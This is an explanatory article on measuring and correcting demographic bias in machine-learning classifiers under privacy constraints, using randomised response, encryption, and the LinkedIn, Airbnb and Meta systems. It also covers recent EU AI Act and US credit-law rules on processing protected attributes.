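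Learned groups can also reveal demographic data. On the reoffending data, one group contained a much higher share of non-white men under 45, and the other a higher share of non-white women aged 25 to 45. Anyone who knew which model assessed a defendant would therefore have a clue to their sex and age.

### Checking how a named group is treated

None of these methods can show that women, or Black applicants, receive equal treatment. Suppose a lender approves 100 applicants and refuses 100, and each of two racial groups has 100 members. The approvals could be split evenly, giving both groups the same approval rate, or 80 to 20, a gap of 60 percentage points. A method that never receives applicants' race can produce the same model and decisions in both cases.

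A robust method limits the losses of large groups, but their error rates can still differ widely. If no large group can have an error rate above 30%, one could still have a rate of 30% and another 5%. The limit also relies on the recorded labels, so it offers no protection if past discrimination distorted them. With learned groups, the fair use conditions hold only for those groups, and a racial minority spread across both could still get worse predictions than it would from a single model. Cai and colleagues do not report accuracy by race.

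An organisation that wants to check a named group therefore needs some information about who belongs to it, though not necessarily for everyone. A voluntary survey with 500 answers from each group would measure a gap in approval rates to within about six percentage points, if the people who answer resemble those who don't. A lender could train its model without the attribute and use such a survey only for auditing.

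## Using protected attributes without letting anyone see them

People may be more willing to report their race if nobody can read their individual answers. An organisation can measure a disparity without reading them, because it only needs group totals. It can ask people to randomise their answers before sending them, calculate with encrypted answers, or divide the data so that no single party can link a person to a group. Companies that do this usually combine several of these methods.

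### Correcting for randomised answers

Randomised response, the method behind the coin-flip survey described earlier, hides individual answers but lets an analyst estimate group totals. With m possible groups, each person reports their true group with probability

π = e^ε / (m − 1 + e^ε),

and each of the other groups with probability 1 / (m − 1 + e^ε). With two groups and ε of about 1.1, π is 0.75, as in the coin-flip survey.

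Let p be the true share of people in group 0 and q the share who report belonging to it. A share πp report it truthfully and a share (1 − π)(1 − p) report it falsely, so

q = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p).

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − (1 − π)) / (2π − 1).

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 100 in group 0 and 900 in group 1. It approves 32% of group 0 and 56% of group 1, a gap of 24 points. If π = 0.75, about 75 members of group 0 report their group truthfully, and about 225 members of group 1 report group 0 by chance. Of these 300 people, the lender approves 24 + 126 = 150, or 50%. It approves 55% of the people who report group 1, so the gap between the reported groups is only 5 points.

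The correction recovers the true figures. The lender approves 536 people, of whom 150 report group 0. The estimated number of approved people who truly belong to group 0 is (150 − 0.25 × 536) / 0.5 = 32. The same calculation for all 1,000 applicants gives (300 − 250) / 0.5 = 100 members of group 0, so the group's estimated approval rate is 32%.

These results are averages, and chance can change the small group's estimate a lot. If ten more approved applicants than expected reported group 0, the corrected count would rise by 20, because the formula divides by 0.5, and the estimated approval rate would be 52 out of 120, or 43%. The random answers alone give the estimate for group 0 a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for group 1. All 1,000 applicants add noise to both estimates, but the noise affects group 0's rate more because the group has only 100 members.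 Reducing its standard deviation to 1.5 points would take 100 times as many applicants. Raising ε to 4.5 would reduce it to just under 2 points, but then only about one answer in 91 would be false.

### Training a fair classifier on randomised answers

In *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) prove that a blind classifier treats the true groups exactly equally if and only if it treats the reported groups exactly equally. This holds for demographic parity, equalized odds and accuracy parity. The reported groups are mixtures of the true groups in different proportions, so their approval rates can be equal only if the true groups' rates are equal.

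The result is less helpful when a small gap remains, since a 5-point gap between the reported groups can hide a 24-point gap between the true ones. It also fails if the classifier uses the randomised answers as an input, because the classifier can then look fair across the reported groups while treating the true groups unequally.

The lender described earlier, which misidentified the group of a quarter of its applicants, had this problem. Its correction left 18 points of a 24-point gap. With randomised response, the lender knows the error rate and can allow for it by lowering the approval rate by 24 points for people who report the first group and raising it by 24 points for the others. Three-quarters of each group get the right adjustment and a quarter get the opposite one, so the true approval rates change from 56% and 32% to 44% for both groups.

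With exact data, adjustments of 12 points would have been enough. The larger adjustments change more decisions, some of them in the wrong direction, which lowers accuracy. They also mean that a random draw made to protect an applicant's privacy can decide whether they get a loan.

Mozannar and colleagues train their classifier in two steps, each using half of the records. The first step uses exponentiated gradient to train a blind classifier whose error rates are nearly equal between reported groups. The second estimates the true groups' error rates and then adjusts the decisions, much as Hardt and colleagues do, to achieve equalized odds for those groups. Because this adjustment uses each person's reported group, new applicants must submit a randomised answer too.

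The paper also gives a limit on the error in the estimated equalized odds gap. It is proportional to

C² / (s²√n), where C = (m − 2 + e^ε) / (e^ε − 1),

n is the number of records and s is the share of them in the smallest subgroup. If that subgroup's share is half as large, the same limit requires 16 times as many records. More groups also make it worse: at ε = 1.1, C is 1.5 for two groups and 3.5 for six. The limit is useful mainly for such comparisons. With a million records, two groups and a smallest subgroup of 5%, it still exceeds 100 percentage points.

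### Calculating with data that nobody can read

Encryption can hide the attribute without adding noise. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón et al., 2018), an early proposal of this kind, uses secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data.

One simple technique splits every value into random pieces. Suppose three approved applicants have the values 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means the applicant belongs to group 0. Each picks a random number from 0 to 99 and sends it to a regulator. Each then sends the lender a second number, chosen so that the two add up to the true value once any hundreds are dropped. The regulator might receive 58, 13 and 90, and the lender 43, 87 and 11. Neither list reveals anything by itself. The lists add up to 161 and 141, which together make 302, or 2 without the hundreds, so two of the approved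 applicants belong to group 0. Training a classifier also requires multiplications and comparisons, which need more elaborate methods.

In a later thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), Kilbertus describes three uses for such calculations: training a fair model, checking an existing one, and verifying its outputs. Applicants keep their protected attributes secret, and the company keeps its model secret. Verifying outputs matters because the company could otherwise pass the check with one model and make decisions with another.

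In *A Distributed Fair Machine Learning Framework with Private Demographic Data Protection*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2019) instead give the demographic data to a third party, which helps the developer train a model without revealing anyone's group. They report that their four methods were fairer and more accurate than existing counterparts on three datasets. But the third party still holds everyone's attribute, and its answers, taken together, could reveal people's groups, as they can with Hamman and colleagues' compliance team.

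Secure computation hides the data during the calculation, but the result can still reveal information about it. A classifier trained on encrypted records can memorise them as easily as one trained on unencrypted records, so preventing membership inference requires a further safeguard such as differential privacy.

### How LinkedIn measures racial disparities

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's system for checking whether its AI treats racial groups in the United States equally. The system combines randomised answers, encryption and divided data.

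About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race in a voluntary survey, and they are not typical of the rest. LinkedIn therefore combines the survey with BISG estimates of each member's probability of belonging to each of six groups. Using its new system, LinkedIn estimated that 23% of white members and 22% of Black members hold senior roles. An earlier analysis of survey respondents alone had found 35% and 33%.

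Two teams take part in each measurement. The responsible AI team has the data on race, and a product team has the results of the AI system under test.

1. The responsible AI team randomises the survey answers at ε = 4.5, which changes 5.26% of them, and combines them with the BISG estimates. It slightly lowers probabilities above 0.825 at random, so that near-certain values don't give away who answered the survey.
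2. It encrypts the member IDs and probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy. The product team encrypts the IDs again, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
3. The product team also sends a table of encrypted IDs and encrypted results, such as whether the AI system made a mistake about a member. The responsible AI team encrypts these IDs a second time.
4. The order of the two encryptions makes no difference, so the same member now has the same doubly encrypted ID in both tables. The responsible AI team uses these IDs to join the tables, deletes them and decrypts the probabilities.
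5. It calculates encrypted totals for each group, and the product team decrypts only those totals.

The last step uses additive homomorphic encryption, which lets someone add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by known ones, without decrypting them. Suppose three members have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being Black, and the system made mistakes about the first and third. The weighted number of mistakes is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and the probabilities add up to 1.5, so the estimated error rate for Black members is 67%. The responsible AI team multiplies both totals by the same secret number before sending them. If that number is 7, the product team sees 7 and 10.5, which give the same rate but hide the original totals.

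The encryption itself hardly affects accuracy. On artificial data with known answers, the encrypted calculation was never wrong by more than 0.0003. The main difficulty was engineering, since testing the two-party system took at least ten times as much effort as testing a comparable system run by one party.

Osoba and colleagues report measurements of two AI systems in use, the first of which ranks members. The researchers compared people in neighbouring positions and checked whether the lower-ranked person later proved more relevant. If this happened regularly with lower-ranked people from a particular group, the system would be underrating that group. To have enough pairs, they merged the six groups into two, with Black, Hispanic and Native American members in one and everyone else in the other. They found no statistically significant sign of bias in the top six positions.

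The quality of the second system's job recommendations did not differ significantly between the six groups at a 96% confidence level. But every group's score was below 80% of the average for the full test data. The researchers think this is because the measurement excludes members outside the United States, where BISG does not apply, and, under local privacy laws, residents of some US states. The excluded members apparently had much higher scores, which a comparison between racial groups cannot explain.

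These results don't rule out a disparity. The researchers report one only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, and the intervals don't account for errors in the race estimates. Weighting members by estimated probabilities can also hide much of a gap, as in the earlier lending examples.

### The argument for a large ε

Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that ε = 4.5 is high for a standalone privacy guarantee. At this setting, a person is 90 times as likely to report their true group as any other particular group. If 1% of respondents belong to a group, someone whose randomised answer names that group has a 48% chance of belonging to it. For a group that makes up 10% of respondents, the chance is 91%.

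Their defence is that the system also protects privacy by encrypting the data, deleting individual records after each measurement, destroying the keys and requiring a minimum number of people. It randomises answers mainly to stop someone from identifying respondents by comparing repeated measurements. A smaller ε would also make the survey much less useful, since nearly two-thirds of the answers would be false at ε = 1.

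This is a reasonable argument for protecting the data from most LinkedIn employees, but the method doesn't protect members from LinkedIn itself. Local differential privacy normally would, but LinkedIn's members gave the company their true answers, and it randomises them only later, before using them in a measurement.

### Airbnb and Meta

Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse in 2020 to measure racial disparities among its US users. The project studies perceived race, which suits the problem because hosts can discriminate based on what they see. According to Fortune (2022), the first results came from 750,000 reservation requests, with race judged from guests' first names and profile photos. Osoba and colleagues note that Airbnb uses a third party for these judgements.

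Airbnb's technical paper *Measuring Discrepancies in Airbnb Guest Acceptance Rates Using Anonymized Demographic Data* (2022) describes encryption that lets data flow in only one direction between the parties. The data also satisfy p-sensitive k-anonymity, which means that at least k records share each combination of potentially identifying details, and those records include at least p different perceived races. Someone who knows a guest's details therefore can't be certain of the guest's perceived race, but may still make a good guess. If a set of five records contains four white guests and one Black guest, guessing "white" is right 80% of the time.

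Black guests succeeded in 91.4% of their booking attempts in 2021, compared with 94.1% for white guests. According to Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024), these figures rose to 94.8% and 96.2% in 2023, narrowing the gap from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4. The relative difference in failure rates shrank much less. Black guests were 46% more likely than white guests to fail to get a booking in 2021, and 37% more likely in 2023.

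Airbnb credits the improvement partly to changes it made for all guests, such as letting more people book without a host's approval and making pending requests more prominent to hosts. The report does not compare users who got these changes with users who didn't, so it can't show how much of the improvement the changes caused.

Meta, which owns Facebook, also corrects the disparities it measures. It built its Variance Reduction System under a 2022 settlement with the US government over discrimination in housing adverts. Austin (2023) explains in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that the system compares the people who have seen an advert with the people eligible to see it, then changes who sees it next. Meta uses the sex that users report and estimates their race with BISG. The system adds noise to group totals for differential privacy.

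For each advert, Meta calculates what it calls the variance:

½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − actual share|.

The shares are proportions of impressions, the number of times adverts appear on users' screens. If men account for half of the eligible impressions but 40% of an advert's actual impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%.

The system reduces the variance by raising or lowering the advertiser's bid for particular users. The component that adjusts bids never receives a user's race or sex. It uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest noisy measurement to predict which adjustment will reduce the variance. To predict this well, it probably has to use clues in the summary about the user's group, as blind rules generally do.

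Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers housing adverts from May to August 2024. Among those with more than 1,000 impressions, 85.5% had a variance of at most 10% for estimated race, above the required 81%. For sex, 95.1% did, above the required 91.7%. Meta proposed Guidehouse as its reviewer and pays it, with the government's consent. Guidehouse calculated these figures from group totals that Meta supplied, so it could check Meta's calculations more thoroughly than the underlying data. The Justice Department announced that court oversight of the system would last until June 27, 2026.

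An outside test also found that the system reduces disparities. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical adverts and switched the system on for one advert in each pair by labelling it as housing. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% for the advert without the system and below 10% for the advert with it. The researchers had to estimate the eligible shares from the corrected adverts, which could have made the system look more effective than it was. But a separate estimate, based on how many people from each group Meta had matched to accounts, gave nearly the same shares.

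Meta's correction also reduced the number of people adverts reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six tests of a hair product advert that the researchers expected to reach mostly Black women, both groups being compared saw the advert less often. The researchers then tried dividing the budget differently, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system, so fairness does not have to cause these losses.

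Meta has voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit adverts, but it seems to have less effect on them. When the researchers labelled the hair product advert as housing, about 43–44% of its audience was Black. With an employment or credit label, the figure was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without the system. This comparison used only one advert and three audiences.

| | LinkedIn | Airbnb | Meta |
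|---|---|---|---|
| Source of data on race | Survey answers and BISG | First names and photos | BISG |
| Who handles it | An internal team, for each measurement | A third party makes the judgements, and Airbnb analyses anonymised data | Meta, which keeps no record of race in its user database |
| Main protection | Randomised answers, encryption and deletion | k-anonymity and encryption | Noise in group totals |
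| Response to a disparity | Measures it only | Measures it, and staff change the product for everyone | Measures it and adjusts who sees adverts |

### Where people remain exposed

LinkedIn's encryption keeps its two teams from reading each other's data, but both work for the same company and could link members' estimated race to the AI system's results by pooling their data and keys. The responsible AI team could also keep the copy it is supposed to delete. Many combinations of surname and postcode give a distinctive set of probabilities, so the team could then recognise some members in the joined table, though it still couldn't read their results. Using an outside organisation, as Airbnb does, makes it harder for one company to misuse the data, but someone outside the company has to judge guests' race from their names and photos.

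Randomised answers protect people less when measurements are repeated. LinkedIn's rules forbid storing a table of randomised answers, which implies that it draws new ones for each measurement. Someone who saw three of a person's answers could take the most common one and be right about 99% of the time. Storing one randomised answer per person and reusing it would prevent this, but it would create the lasting record that LinkedIn wants to avoid. Outsiders never see the individual answers, so the risk comes mainly from people inside the company.

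Meta also takes repeated measurements during an advertising campaign. Imana and colleagues could not find the system's ε in Meta's documentation, although Guidehouse notes that an agreement from January 2023 defines the privacy settings. They also question what the noise protects, since anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can calculate the same race estimate. The noise makes it harder for outsiders to check Meta's figures. Meta replaces negative noisy counts with zero. Guidehouse found that this could make adverts with few impressions look more equal than they are, but concluded that the replacement did not affect its findings.

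Encryption does not correct mistaken estimates. In tests on artificial data, Guidehouse found that Meta's results depended on the BISG probability required to assign someone to a group. Deleting individual estimates protects people from misuse, but also prevents them from seeing or correcting what the company assumed about them.

Knowing that a disparity exists is also not enough to correct it. A product team at LinkedIn can detect a problem from group averages, but can't use them to determine whose ranking to change. Airbnb can improve its service for everyone, though this may leave much of the disparity in place. Setting a different threshold for each group could correct the disparity directly, but a lender would need each new applicant's group to apply the right one. Even if the group stayed encrypted, the lender's decisions would reveal the group of any applicant who scored between the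 thresholds.

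## What the law lets organisations do with demographic data

A lender might break the law by asking for applicants' race or letting a decision depend on it, even if it could hide that information from all its staff. In the European Union, the first obstacle is data protection law, which restricts how organisations handle some demographic data, whatever the purpose. In the United States, the first obstacle is usually discrimination law, which recognises two kinds of claim.

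Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, such as charging women more than men for the same loan. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking policy that harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. For example, a minimum income for borrowers might exclude more women than men. The CFPB's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) ended disparate-impact liability under the main US credit discrimination law. Under the earlier test it describes, such a policy could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well with a policy that had less unequal effects.

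Group thresholds can remove a disparate impact, but only by treating applicants differently according to their group. A lender that tries to avoid a disparate impact claim may therefore expose itself to a disparate treatment claim, and vice versa.

### Collecting the attribute

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans collecting, storing, analysing or otherwise processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Article 9 also covers data "revealing" a person's racial or ethnic origin, so an estimate of race from a surname and address probably falls under the ban.

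Sex and age are not special categories, so an organisation still needs a lawful reason to process them but not an Article 9 exception. This makes it much easier in Europe to compare a classifier's results for men and women than for ethnic groups.

One exception to the ban is explicit consent. People must be free to refuse, which is doubtful if they fear that refusing will count against them. Those who agree may also differ from those who don't. Another exception covers processing for reasons of "substantial public interest" under EU or national law, and the EU's AI Act relies on it to let organisations look for bias.

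In the United States, lenders generally may not ask borrowers about their race, but they must ask mortgage applicants. Auditors can therefore use reported race for mortgages but mostly have to estimate it for other loans. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, passed in 1974, also lets lenders ask about some other protected attributes for specific purposes. For example, a lender may ask whether an applicant is married in order to work out its legal rights if the borrower doesn't repay.

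### Testing for bias under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Its original Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. A bank that bought such a system could not rely on this provision to test the system for bias.

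The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a. The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025, the European Parliament and the Council approved it in June 2026, and it took effect in late July. Article 4a covers providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, whether or not they are high-risk. The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

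1. It cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
2. It limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
3. It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
4. It does not send the data to other parties or let them gain access.
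5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The permission covers only biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to look for such biases. Other organisations may look for them, for example in tools that score applications for public permits or licences, but Article 4a does not require them to.

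The fourth condition could make outside audits difficult. An arrangement like Airbnb's, in which a third party handles data on perceived race, would be hard to reconcile with it. Encrypted calculations that never show anyone the readable data might be acceptable, but Article 4a does not mention them.

The EU's data protection authorities influenced the final wording. In the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported a broader permission in principle, because uncorrected bias may put more people at risk than the processing does. But they objected that the Commission's draft had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems, and to "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. The final text requires strict necessity in both cases.

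The authorities also wanted to limit the permission for other systems to cases where the likely harm was "sufficiently serious", but the final text lists kinds of harm without setting a minimum level of seriousness. An organisation could therefore argue that quite a small disparity has "a negative impact on fundamental rights". Data protection authorities will often judge that argument, since the EDPB and EDPS expect them to supervise processing under Article 4a.

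The omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to look for bias. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Providers can already use Article 4a to prepare.

The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR itself in a separate bill in November 2025, and the AI omnibus does not contain them. An organisation that relies on Article 4a must still comply with the rest of the GDPR.

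### The end of disparate-impact liability in US credit law

In the United States, disparate-impact law has given lenders a strong reason to test for bias, because a lender could be liable for a disparity it had never measured. A CFPB rule removed much of that reason for loans other than mortgages. The agency published the rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026).

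The CFPB's main argument concerns the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under employment law in 1971 and housing law in 2015. In the housing case, it relied heavily on the effects-based wording of the Fair Housing Act, which makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The credit law makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other attributes, and has no similar phrase. For almost 50 years, regulators had relied instead on reports in which congressional committees said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB gives those reports less weight than the text of the law.

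The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Critics pointed out that the 2015 decision also allowed disparate-impact claims under a second part of the housing law, which covers property loans and has no phrase about effects. The agency replied that this part contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. The credit law has no such exemption.

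Critics also noted that punitive damages under the credit law depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The agency answered that the wording could refer to different degrees of intent.

Neither side's reading is clearly right. The second housing provision shows that a law can cover disparate impact without mentioning effects in the same sentence, but the Supreme Court said little about why. Two federal appeals courts had accepted disparate-impact claims in credit, though a higher court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more had assumed, without deciding, that such claims were possible. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether they are. Since 2024, courts have had to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency. Greenberg Traurig therefore considers it unclear whether courts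 will accept the CFPB's interpretation (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

The agency also argues that disparate-impact liability encourages behaviour that discrimination law forbids. Lenders examine their results by race and may then change their policies to make those results more equal, which the CFPB thinks could conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Critics replied that the proposal gave no examples of lenders doing this, and that approving one applicant need not mean refusing another.

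The technical evidence partly supports the agency, because closing a large gap in approval rates usually requires either the protected attribute or proxies for it. But disparate-impact law did not require equal approval rates. A lender could train several ordinary models, measure the gap for each, and use the one with the smallest gap among those that were about equally accurate. No applicant's race would affect that model's decision about them.

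Critics also argued that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decisions, because a model has no motives and its developers may not know that it disadvantages a group. The CFPB replied that Congress chose not to cover unintended effects and that the law still prohibits proxies chosen in order to discriminate, but that prohibition doesn't help an applicant harmed by a disparity nobody intended.

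Some lenders that supported the rule asked the agency to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check for discrimination. The agency declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority to advise on other laws. Lenders can still run such tests without this confirmation.

### Where unequal effects can still be unlawful

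The CFPB's rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, so mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims. State laws also remain in force, and 14 state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections in lending and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

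Federal agencies, by contrast, are ceasing to enforce disparate-impact claims. In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing them.

New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, covering lending, housing and employment. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. The association objects that a claimant could rely on national or state figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and would not have to show that a gap was large or statistically meaningful. It also says that lenders would have to prove that no less discriminatory policy could achieve the same goal (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

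The association argues that the surest way to avoid liability would be to consider race, which federal law forbids. This worry is reasonable if a claimant can win by showing any gap at all, but weaker if the lender can defend a policy by showing that it predicts repayment well and that the alternatives are worse. That defence still requires the lender to test alternatives, and so to know or estimate the race of people in its test data.

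According to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), the National Urban League and an association of community development groups challenged the CFPB's rule in a Massachusetts federal court on 29 October 2026. They want to restore disparate-impact liability and reverse the rule's other changes. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second lawsuit against the rule.

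### Training with the attribute

Article 4a of the amended AI Act permits bias "correction" as well as detection, so a European developer that meets the conditions can use race to reweight training records or penalise disparities. For high-risk systems, those conditions apply to training, validation and testing data.

Deleting the data as required may not remove all traces of them, because a model can memorise some of its training records. Article 4a does not mention what a finished model retains. A regulator might regard differential privacy as one of the "state-of-the-art" measures that the second condition requires. Developers would then have to check whether it reduced accuracy for the small groups they were trying to help.

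US law is less clear about using demographic data in training. A blind classifier gives the same result to two applicants with the same features, so it appears to avoid disparate treatment. But it may rely on proxies, such as long hair, which a blind method rewarded in Lipton and colleagues' hiring simulation. Under the CFPB's new commentary, neutral criteria are still unlawful if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected attribute. A lender that trained its model to favour such features might struggle to argue that the advantage was unintentional.

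A court could distinguish between making a process fairer and changing its results for particular people. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven had discriminated by throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of the candidates' race. But the court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to offer everyone a fair opportunity. By analogy, a lender would face less legal risk if it compared models before using any of them than if it changed decisions after seeing who had been refused. However, *Ricci* concerned employment and does not settle how credit law treats a fairness penalty.

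### Deciding with the attribute

In ordinary US lending, using a higher threshold for one race or sex is disparate treatment, even if it reduces a disparity. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits different cut-off scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin on employment tests. Separate thresholds are the most accurate way to equalise approval rates, but they are often unlawful in the fields where people most want to reduce disparities.

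Age is a partial exception in credit. A lender may use it in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as the system doesn't count being elderly against an applicant.

Special-purpose credit programs were a larger exception. Under the old rules, a for-profit lender could create a program for people who would otherwise probably be refused credit or offered worse terms. The lender needed a written plan, but it could limit the program to people with a common characteristic, such as race or sex, and ask applicants about it. Lenders could therefore use the attribute openly, but only to decide who was eligible for a particular program.

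The CFPB's new rule prohibits or restricts programs that target customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. The agency also withdrew its earlier guidance on these programs in June, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026). The credit law still has separate exemptions for programs that other laws expressly authorise for economically disadvantaged people, and for some programs run by nonprofit organisations.

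It is unclear whether Article 4a would let a lender in the EU use race as a live input to a classifier. "Correction" could include adjusting the classifier's decisions as it makes them. The article also covers deployers, many of which never train a model and might only be able to correct its outputs.

Several parts of the text support the opposite reading. For providers of high-risk systems, Article 4a is tied to their duties concerning training, validation and testing data. The organisation must also delete the special-category data once it has corrected the bias. A lender with group thresholds could delete each applicant's race after the decision, but it would need the race of every new applicant for as long as it used the thresholds.

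The strict necessity requirement is another difficulty. If a blind classifier could reduce the disparity enough, a regulator could argue that the lender did not need anyone's race at decision time, and the lender might reply that the blind version is much less accurate. Article 4a does not specify how much accuracy an organisation must give up before the more intrusive method becomes necessary. The more natural reading is that it allows periodic checks on real applicants, but not the permanent use of race in individual decisions.

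Even when an organisation may lawfully process demographic data, EU equality law limits how it can use them. The law prohibits less favourable treatment because of race in employment and in access to goods and services, with limited room for positive action. It also restricts the use of sex. Since December 2012, for example, insurers have had to offer men and women the same premiums on new policies. An organisation may therefore be able to collect data on customers' sex fairly easily but be unable to use them in pricing.

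Medical predictions raise different issues because Article 9 has a separate exception for health care, and because an accurate diagnosis for one patient does not normally deny anything to another.

### Which designs the rules favour

The table applies these rules to a classifier that assesses applicants for ordinary loans. The EU column concerns race or ethnicity.

| Use of the attribute | European Union | United States |
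|---|---|---|
| Input to each decision | Article 4a probably does not allow it, and equality law is a further obstacle | Unlawful for race and sex, with a limited exception for age |
| Training only | Allowed if strictly necessary and all six conditions are met | Uncertain, especially if the method rewards proxies |
| Auditing only | Allowed on the same conditions | Generally possible, often with estimates, but the CFPB declined to give explicit assurance |
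| No use at all | Hard to reconcile with a high-risk provider's duty to look for bias from December 2027 | Carries less legal risk since July 2026, except for mortgages and under some state laws |

European law thus favours classifiers that are trained and tested with the demographic attribute but do not use it to make decisions. However, the deletion rule makes long-term monitoring harder. A disparity can return when the applicants or the economy change, and an organisation that has deleted its data would have to collect new data to detect it.

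US law favours blind classifiers too, but gives lenders less reason to find out how those classifiers treat different groups. Testing can even create a legal risk, because if a lender discovers a large gap between groups and keeps the same model, a claimant might use that knowledge as evidence of intent to discriminate. A car-loan company that fears such a claim may prefer not to measure the gap.

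Banks still need to test for disparate impact if they also offer mortgages or lend in states with their own disparate-impact rules. One commenter told the CFPB that the new rule was therefore unlikely to change banks' compliance programs much. The rule may matter more for specialised lenders, such as those that offer only car loans or credit cards, because the Fair Housing Act does not usually apply to them.
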